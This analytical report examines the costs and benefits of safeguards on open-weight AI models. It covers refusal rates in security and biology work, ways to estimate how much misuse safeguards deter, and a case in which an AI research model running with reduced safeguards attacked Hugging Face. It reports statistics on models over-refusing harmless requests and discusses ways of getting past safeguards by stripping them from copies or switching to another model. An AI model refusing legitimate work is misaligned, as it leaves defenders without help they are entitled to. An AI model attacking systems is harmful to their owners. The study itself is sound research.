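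To work out what the intruder had done, the security team then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, build a timeline, identify the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The material was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

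The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. Hugging Face says analysing the log with AI took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company.

The intruder did not face the same trouble with safeguards. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own cyber evaluations and said the main driver was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own systems before an incident. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

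The case doesn't give a value for f. Hugging Face did not publish how many requests the hosted models refused or how long the team spent on them before switching. Commey notes that measuring GLM-5.2's contribution would require matched trials of incident response.

The refusals also came from hosted services, while f in the release formula concerns the safeguards that come with published weights. The case is mildly reassuring about those safeguards, because the disclosure names Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, so an open-weight model apparently did the job without anyone removing its safeguards. The episode is better evidence that open weights are valuable to defenders than that the safeguards on those weights hinder them.

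Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice, which many organisations lack. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are also pushing security companies towards products that combine several models, and towards open-weight models they host themselves. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) also complains that restrictive models slow down incident response.

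### Refusals in security work

The best count of refusals comes from the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, but it varied widely by model, from 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, the only open-weight model.

The refusal rate also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis and 18.9% about incident response. They refused none about log analysis, although hosted models blocked that task at Hugging Face. When the material contains live attack code, the type of task is evidently a poor guide to whether a model will refuse. In the competition, the models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared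 with 11.2% of the rest.

The refusal rates reported by Campbell and colleagues may not be upper bounds, as they describe them. They detected refusals by searching answers for phrases typical of refusals, and based the upper-bound claim on a hand check of 200 answers, in which the detector marked 50% as refusals and human reviewers only 35%. But the detector marked only 12.2% of the full set, so the checked answers were not representative. The published agreement figures imply that 65 of the 100 marked answers were real refusals, and that the detector missed five among the other 100. Applying those error rates to the full set gives about 12.3%, almost the same as the original figure. This correction is rough, since it depends on only five missed refusals.

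There is no comparable count for newer models. Anthropic described the safeguards on its hosted model Fable 5 as "still stricter than would be ideal", and security researchers said in SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* that the model blocked harmless tasks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that the safeguards divert requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. But most sessions presumably have nothing to do with security, so a security team could trigger the safeguards far more often.

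Companies that host open-weight models can also create friction by adding their own defences. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, one added defence made Google's open-weight Gemma refuse more than half of the safe prompts in a test of excessive caution.

### Refusals in biology

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests. The requests came in groups of three, with the same task applied to different target proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Models have no good reason to refuse the harmless version. The study also included 15 requests that any model should refuse.

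The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Weights | Harmless requests refused | Clearly harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 57.9% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | closed | 3.0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | open | 0.4% | 89.3% |
| GLM-5 | open | 0.4% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 0.0% | 1.3% |

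Open-weight models have values of f at both extremes, so no single value is typical of them. Nemotron's result suggests that an open-weight model can refuse most blatant requests with almost no friction for legitimate users. But Nemotron refused only 6.8% of requests about the most sensitive proteins when they were framed as ordinary research, so a misuser who avoided stating a harmful aim might rarely trigger its safeguards.

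Stricter safeguards did not always add measurable protection. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of harmless requests, up from 32.9% for Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5 already refused every request about the most sensitive proteins. The test didn't include jailbreaks, so the stricter safeguards may have helped in ways it couldn't detect.

Such high rates on hosted models can be deliberate. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it knowingly accepted many false alarms in biology because misuse could be catastrophic. For Fable 5, Anthropic also widened its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its filter blocks as a precaution. Published weights would not include such a filter. Weidener and colleagues reached every model through a hosted interface, so even their open-weight results may reflect a host's filtering.

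Some of these refusals also fall outside f, which covers only defensive work, such as designing a vaccine. Refusing to help improve an industrial enzyme, for example, reduces the general benefits of a release instead.

Refusals disrupt automated work more, because there may be nobody to reword the request. If each step of a 20-step job had an independent 3% chance of refusal, 46% of jobs would have at least one refusal. In practice, refusals cluster in certain tasks, so more jobs would finish without a refusal than this calculation suggests, while others would fail almost every time.

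### Stating a legitimate purpose

Defenders don't seem to get better treatment by explaining why they need help. In the student competition, 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, were refused, compared with 11.6% of other requests. This may be because students mentioned authorisation more often when asking for something sensitive. To check this, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from refused requests and tried again, which lowered the refusal rate for requests that had mentioned authorisation from 21.8% to 13.7%. This supports their view that the claims themselves provoke refusals, but some of the requests might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change.

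Weidener and colleagues ran a similar test on five models with 36 of their requests, adding a standing instruction that described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of harmless requests rose from 41.7% to 61.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 91.7% to 100%. These figures come from only 12 harmless requests, each repeated five times, and the margins of error for Sonnet overlap, although the paper says otherwise. The instruction may not have increased refusals, but there is no sign that it reduced them.

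A user's stated intent may be unreliable, since an attacker can also claim a legitimate purpose. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) suggest ignoring stated intent and judging a request by its technical content. Their criteria include how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make similar requests.

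Hosted providers can also verify users. Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give approved security professionals a less restricted service. However, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says some verified users still get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. The developer of an open-weight model can't verify the people who download it, so the model's default safeguards have to treat a hospital's security team and a would-be attacker the same way.

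### Losses in general ability

Durable safeguards could cause friction even when a model never refuses, by making it less capable. The filtering experiments are fairly encouraging, since the models lost little ability outside the filtered subject. Some other durable safeguards did more damage, either to models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects or to their general knowledge.

Legitimate users who need material that was filtered out of a model's training data will find this harder to get around than a refusal, because rewording the question can't recover knowledge the model never had. O'Brien and colleagues showed that supplying the relevant documents can help, so a researcher with a good library would lose less than a volunteer without one.

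In tests of Fable 5, safeguards lowered scores much more on some kinds of work than on others. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* reports that it scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, about 4% lower than the 88% scored by the less restricted Mythos 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards cut Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. These losses come from a hosted filter that blocks or diverts requests, so they don't carry over to open weights. But they show that an average value of f could be far too low for a biodefence laboratory and too high for a software maintainer.

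### Users who can't remove safeguards

Anyone can modify an open-weight model, which limits how much its safeguards can hinder legitimate users (f). Suppose a small software team would lose 100 hours a year to refusals, but could find and check a copy without the safeguards in 15. If the copy works as well as the original, the team need not lose more than about 15 hours.

That ceiling only helps people who are free to use such a copy. A hospital, bank or government agency may have internal rules against it, or legal duties that make it too risky, while misusers can ignore both. Campbell and colleagues make the same point about automated defence, where attackers can choose an unrestricted model or remove a model's refusals, but defenders have to follow their organisation's rules.

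Suppose rule-bound organisations provide 60% of a model's defensive value and lose 13% of their share to safeguards, while everyone else loses 2%. Overall f is then 0.6 × 0.13 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.09. Rule-bound organisations account for nearly all of that loss, and their part of f is the least likely to shrink as stripped copies spread.

The one good option left for rule-bound users is to switch to another developer's official release, as Hugging Face did. Several open-weight models in the biology test refused almost no harmless requests, so a suitable one may be easy to find, but some organisations may also have rules against models from particular countries. Misusers can switch too, so an official release that rarely refuses lowers both the deterred share δ and f.

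### Is 0.13 a reasonable value?

The 12.2% refusal rate in the student competition is not evidence for Commey's 0.13. It weights every request equally and averages over two hosted models and one open-weight model. It also does not measure what happened after a refusal or any loss of general ability.

The open-weight model's 6.6% refusal rate is a better starting point, but f could still vary widely. If users lose a quarter of a refused request's value on average, f is about 0.017. If refused requests are three times as valuable as the others and users lose all of that value, f is about 0.175. To be worth including in the earlier worked example, safeguards would have to deter 6% of opportunistic misuse at the lower value of f and 44% at the higher one.

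The lower end seems more plausible for a person who can rephrase a question or switch to another model. The higher end could apply to an automated system defending against an attack in progress, especially since the competition's refusals were most common in hardening and malware analysis. To narrow the range, researchers would need to give similar defenders the same open-weight model with and without its default safeguards and compare how much they protect.

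## How could the share of misuse deterred be measured?

Case reports miss people who gave up after a refusal, and people who never tried because of a model's reputation are even harder to detect. Those who carried on may have switched to a different model, so a drop in incidents involving one model doesn't necessarily mean a drop overall.

Researchers therefore can't measure δ by counting incidents. They first have to decide what to count, and then estimate what would have happened without the safeguards.

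### Fewer attempts or less harm

A fall in attempts to misuse one model, a fall in attempts to misuse any AI model, and a fall in harm are easy to confuse.

Suppose 100 casual misusers would try an open-weight model if it had no safeguards, and 20 of them would succeed, each harming one person. With safeguards, 40 still use the model, 35 switch to another model and 25 stop using AI for this purpose. Attempts with the original model fall by 60%, but attempts with any AI model fall by only 25%. Harm may fall by even less, because the people who give up are often those who would have failed anyway.

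| Response to the safeguards | People | Would have succeeded without safeguards | Still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using this model | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Switch to another AI model | 35 | 6 | 5 |
| Stop using AI | 25 | 2 | 1, with an older tool |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 18 |

In this example, harm falls by 10%. A researcher could report a deterred share of 60%, 25% or 10% for the same people and safeguards. In the earlier worked example, safeguards had to deter about 33% of opportunistic misuse. Only the 60% figure would meet that requirement.

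Commey's formula multiplies δ by m_O, the harm from opportunistic misuse, so δ must be the percentage reduction in that harm. As in the time-budget calculation, the percentage is higher if it counts only the harm that the release adds. If 15 of the 100 people would have succeeded without the release, the release adds five victims and the safeguards prevent two of those five, a reduction of 40% instead of 10%.

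Either percentage can be used for δ if m_O covers the same harm as the percentage, since 10% of 20 victims and 40% of 5 victims are both two victims. Applying the 40% to all 20 victims would overstate the benefit fourfold. Comparing open release with and without safeguards requires only the product, δm_O, so a researcher who could directly estimate the harm prevented wouldn't need δ.

### What developers report

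Commey lists six inputs to release decisions that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different defenders take to get a substitute they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection
- how many attackers could act only because of an easy public release, and how much harm they would do
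- how much extra defensive work comes from wider participation, and whether it costs more to turn a model's abilities into attacks or into protection
- how often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive material can stay on the defender's own systems

δ isn't on this list. The fourth item is close to m_O. It would show how much casual misuse a release could enable, but not how much of that the safeguards prevent. Commey also wants providers to collect evidence on users who move to substitute services, which would help to separate a fall in attempts with one model from a fall in attempts with any model.

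*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that developers consider how many malicious actors exist, how motivated they are and what other tools they have. It also recommends that developers test models with and without safeguards, record the testers' expertise, resources and time, and compare past risk predictions with what happened after similar models were released.

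Those records would help, but the tests would probably understate δ. When a red team has less time or money than a real attacker, NIST suggests compensating with extra resources or an easier task. That is sensible for a developer trying not to miss a danger, but it also makes the testers better at getting past safeguards than a casual misuser would be.

In a November 2026 framework produced jointly by Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues concentrate on the worst case. They want developers to simulate tampering before release and to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and a copy without them. After release, developers would monitor modified copies on public sites and watch for abuse of comparable hosted models. They say that add-on filters deter unsophisticated actors, but they give no figure. A large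 safety gap means that removing the safeguards would add a lot of dangerous capability, but it doesn't measure how many people the safeguards stop.

Zhang's taxonomy could help developers describe whom they expect to stop. It has five tiers for would-be misusers' time horizons, from under 24 hours to more than six months, and five for their budgets, from under $1,000 to more than $10 million. Few developers are that specific. Zhang examined 12 developers' safety policies. Magic's described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others used undefined labels such as "low-skilled", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no particular attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published nothing of this kind.

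Zhang designed the taxonomy for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its lowest time tier is too broad for casual misuse. It groups a person with ten minutes to spare with one who has 20 hours, although a barrier that takes half an hour to get past would stop only the first.

### Lessons from DDoS-for-hire

Hughes and colleagues compare AI safeguards to "whack-a-mole" policing, in which criminal services keep coming back but each closure makes crime a little harder and more expensive. Researchers have studied this kind of policing closely for DDoS attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, with prices starting at a few dollars a month. Police believe most of the customers are minors. These customers are a reasonable comparison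 for opportunistic misusers of AI, and researchers can count the attacks.

The largest operation against booters began in December 2022, when police seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 biggest services. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked with the police on the operation, evaluated it in *Assessing the Aftermath* using millions of attack records and the web traffic to the seized sites. More than half of the sites returned, typically within a day, but their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors. Worldwide attacks fell by only 20–40%. Customers moving to other booters could explain part of the gap between the fall in visits and the fall in attacks, and misusers can likewise switch between AI models.

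The effect on attacks lasted about six weeks at most. If attacks were otherwise steady, a drop of 20–40% for six weeks would prevent only 2–5% of a year's attacks. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, and this time every service returned, typically within two days. Vu and colleagues found little effect on the number of attacks, but they found signs in online discussions that the campaign had made users feel less safe and led some operators to quit.

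The apparent effect of an earlier seizure, of 15 booter sites in December 2018, depends on how it is measured. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. Traffic to "reflectors", the computers that attackers use to amplify an attack, fell immediately, but the traffic reaching victims and the number of attacks did not change significantly. Other research, using different attack records, found that attacks fell significantly for a few weeks.

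Police have also tried to discourage customers directly. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for DDoS services that DDoS attacks were illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, a 2019 evaluation by Ben Collier and colleagues found that attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Similar adverts in other European countries had mixed, short-term results.

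The trend in other countries gives a rough idea of what would have happened in the UK without the adverts. For example, if attacks elsewhere had grown by 50%, keeping UK attacks level would have prevented a third of the UK attacks that would otherwise have happened. The comparison is imperfect because the adverts targeted people searching in the UK, while the study counted attacks on UK targets, and some attackers are in a different country from their victims.

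Randomising who sees a warning would give a clearer measure. The National Crime Agency has run fake booter sites that show a warning to people who register. Researchers could show the warning to a random half of the visitors to such a site and compare how many in each half try to order an attack. This comparison would still miss people who left and bought an attack elsewhere.

None of these results gives a value of δ for an AI model. A seizure takes away a service that people already use, whereas default safeguards are in place from the start. Police adverts work partly through fear of getting caught, which a refusal from a model on someone's own computer is unlikely to cause. Police can also seize a booter again when it returns, but nobody can recall a copy of a model whose safeguards have been stripped out.

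How long the effects last probably matters more than their size. If deterrence fades within weeks even when police can act again, a developer needs a good reason to assume that δ will stay constant for years.

### Prices and downloads

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for AI-made nudes as a rough measure of whether safeguards are working. Safeguards that are harder to bypass should push prices up. The measure works better for hosted models, because the seller of an open-weight model has to pay only once to remove the safeguards. If removal costs $500, it adds 50 cents per customer for a seller with 1,000 customers, and 5 cents for one with 10,000.

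Prices also depend on demand, competition and the cost of computing, and some offers are fake. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams on cybercrime forums in 2026, often involving fake access to Claude.

Researchers could compare what hosting companies charge for a model and for a copy with its safeguards removed, since the two cost about the same to run. If the original costs $1 for a given amount of use and the copy costs $1.30, some customers are willing to pay at least 30 cents more to avoid the safeguards. Many of those customers may be legitimate, though. To estimate the share of misuse deterred, researchers would also need to know how many misusers give up as the price rises.

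Comparing downloads of the original model with downloads of copies that have had their safeguards removed shows how popular those copies are. It can't show how many people the safeguards deterred, because those people may have downloaded neither.

After the booter seizures, police redirected the seized addresses to a page that Vu and colleagues ran, which let them record who still visited. A model-sharing site that removes a popular stripped copy could similarly count how many visitors to the removed copy's page download another stripped copy, take the original or leave. This would give a rough estimate of how easily people switch, although some who leave will find a copy elsewhere. Tse and colleagues describe methods for identifying the original model behind a modified copy, which could help researchers find unlabelled stripped copies.

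### Comparing releases

Another approach is to compare misuse of models with stronger and weaker safeguards. But the models also differ in ability, popularity and hardware requirements. If a weakly protected model causes more harm, that may be because it is more capable.

Comparing the same model before and after a change avoids some of this. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model for 11 days before publishing the weights. But after publication, known incidents could fall while actual misuse rises, because misuse is harder to detect when people run the model privately. Researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on the developer, such as the number of schools reporting fake nudes of pupils. They would also need several releases and far more than 11 days of data to separate the effect of publication from ordinary fluctuations.

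Random assignment to two versions of an open-weight model is possible only in a trial, since the public can download whichever version they prefer.

### Trials with novices

A trial would give novices the same open-weight model with or without safeguards. NIST warns that imitating malicious actors realistically can be too dangerous or unethical, for instance if it means making intimate images of real people without their consent. Researchers could instead train the model to refuse a harmless subject, such as growing tomatoes, the way developers train it to refuse dangerous ones. Participants could remove the safeguards, look for a copy with the safeguards already removed, switch to another model, search the web or quit. Researchers would record what participants did to measure how much the safeguards reduced attempts with this model and with any model, and would use participants' success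 rate as a proxy for harm.

Using a harmless subject biases the results in both directions. Participants growing tomatoes feel no guilt and don't fear arrest, so they may persist where a real misuser would stop. But they also have no grudge or expected profit to motivate them, so they may stop where a real misuser would persist. Paying only those who finish would be more realistic than paying by the hour. Minor design choices can also matter a great deal. Zhang cites research on AI and biology tests in which small differences in participants' expertise and resources had large, unexpected effects.

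The trial would also have to be fairly large. Suppose half of the participants without safeguards succeed and a fifth of those with safeguards do, so the deterred share is 60%. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 74%. With 400 in each group, it would narrow to about 50% to 68%.

Studies of difficult tasks need many more participants. If only 5% succeed without safeguards and 2% with them, the deterred share is still 60%, but researchers would need about 1,360 people in each group to match the precision that 100 gave on the easier task. Measuring δ is therefore much more practical for quick misuse, such as making a fake image, than for writing malware.

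A single trial measures δ at one moment. Researchers could repeat it with new participants every few months to see how much easier it has become to find a stripped copy. If δ were 0.6 at release and 0.3 six months later, deterrence would have a half-life of about six months. For this to work, the "stripped copies" of the tomato-refusing model would have to be as easy to find as real stripped copies. Researchers could arrange this by copying how the real ones appear in search results.

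### Expert estimates

Until someone runs such trials, developers will probably have to rely on expert judgement. If asked for δ directly, one expert may think of attempts with a single model while another thinks of harm. It would be better to ask how long casual misusers would persist, how many would look for another model and how many would find one, and then calculate δ from the answers.

Researchers could also test the experts' accuracy by asking them to predict the results of a novice trial before it starts. NIST's proposal to compare past predictions with real outcomes would test it too. Agreement between experts is weaker evidence of accuracy, since they may all be relying on the same few published cases.

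Even a wide range of estimates can be enough for a decision. If the experts' range for δ is 0.4 to 0.8 and the break-even point is 0.33, safeguards are worth including anywhere in that range, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change that. If the range is 0.2 to 0.7, the decision depends on whether δ is above 0.33, and paying for a trial makes more sense.
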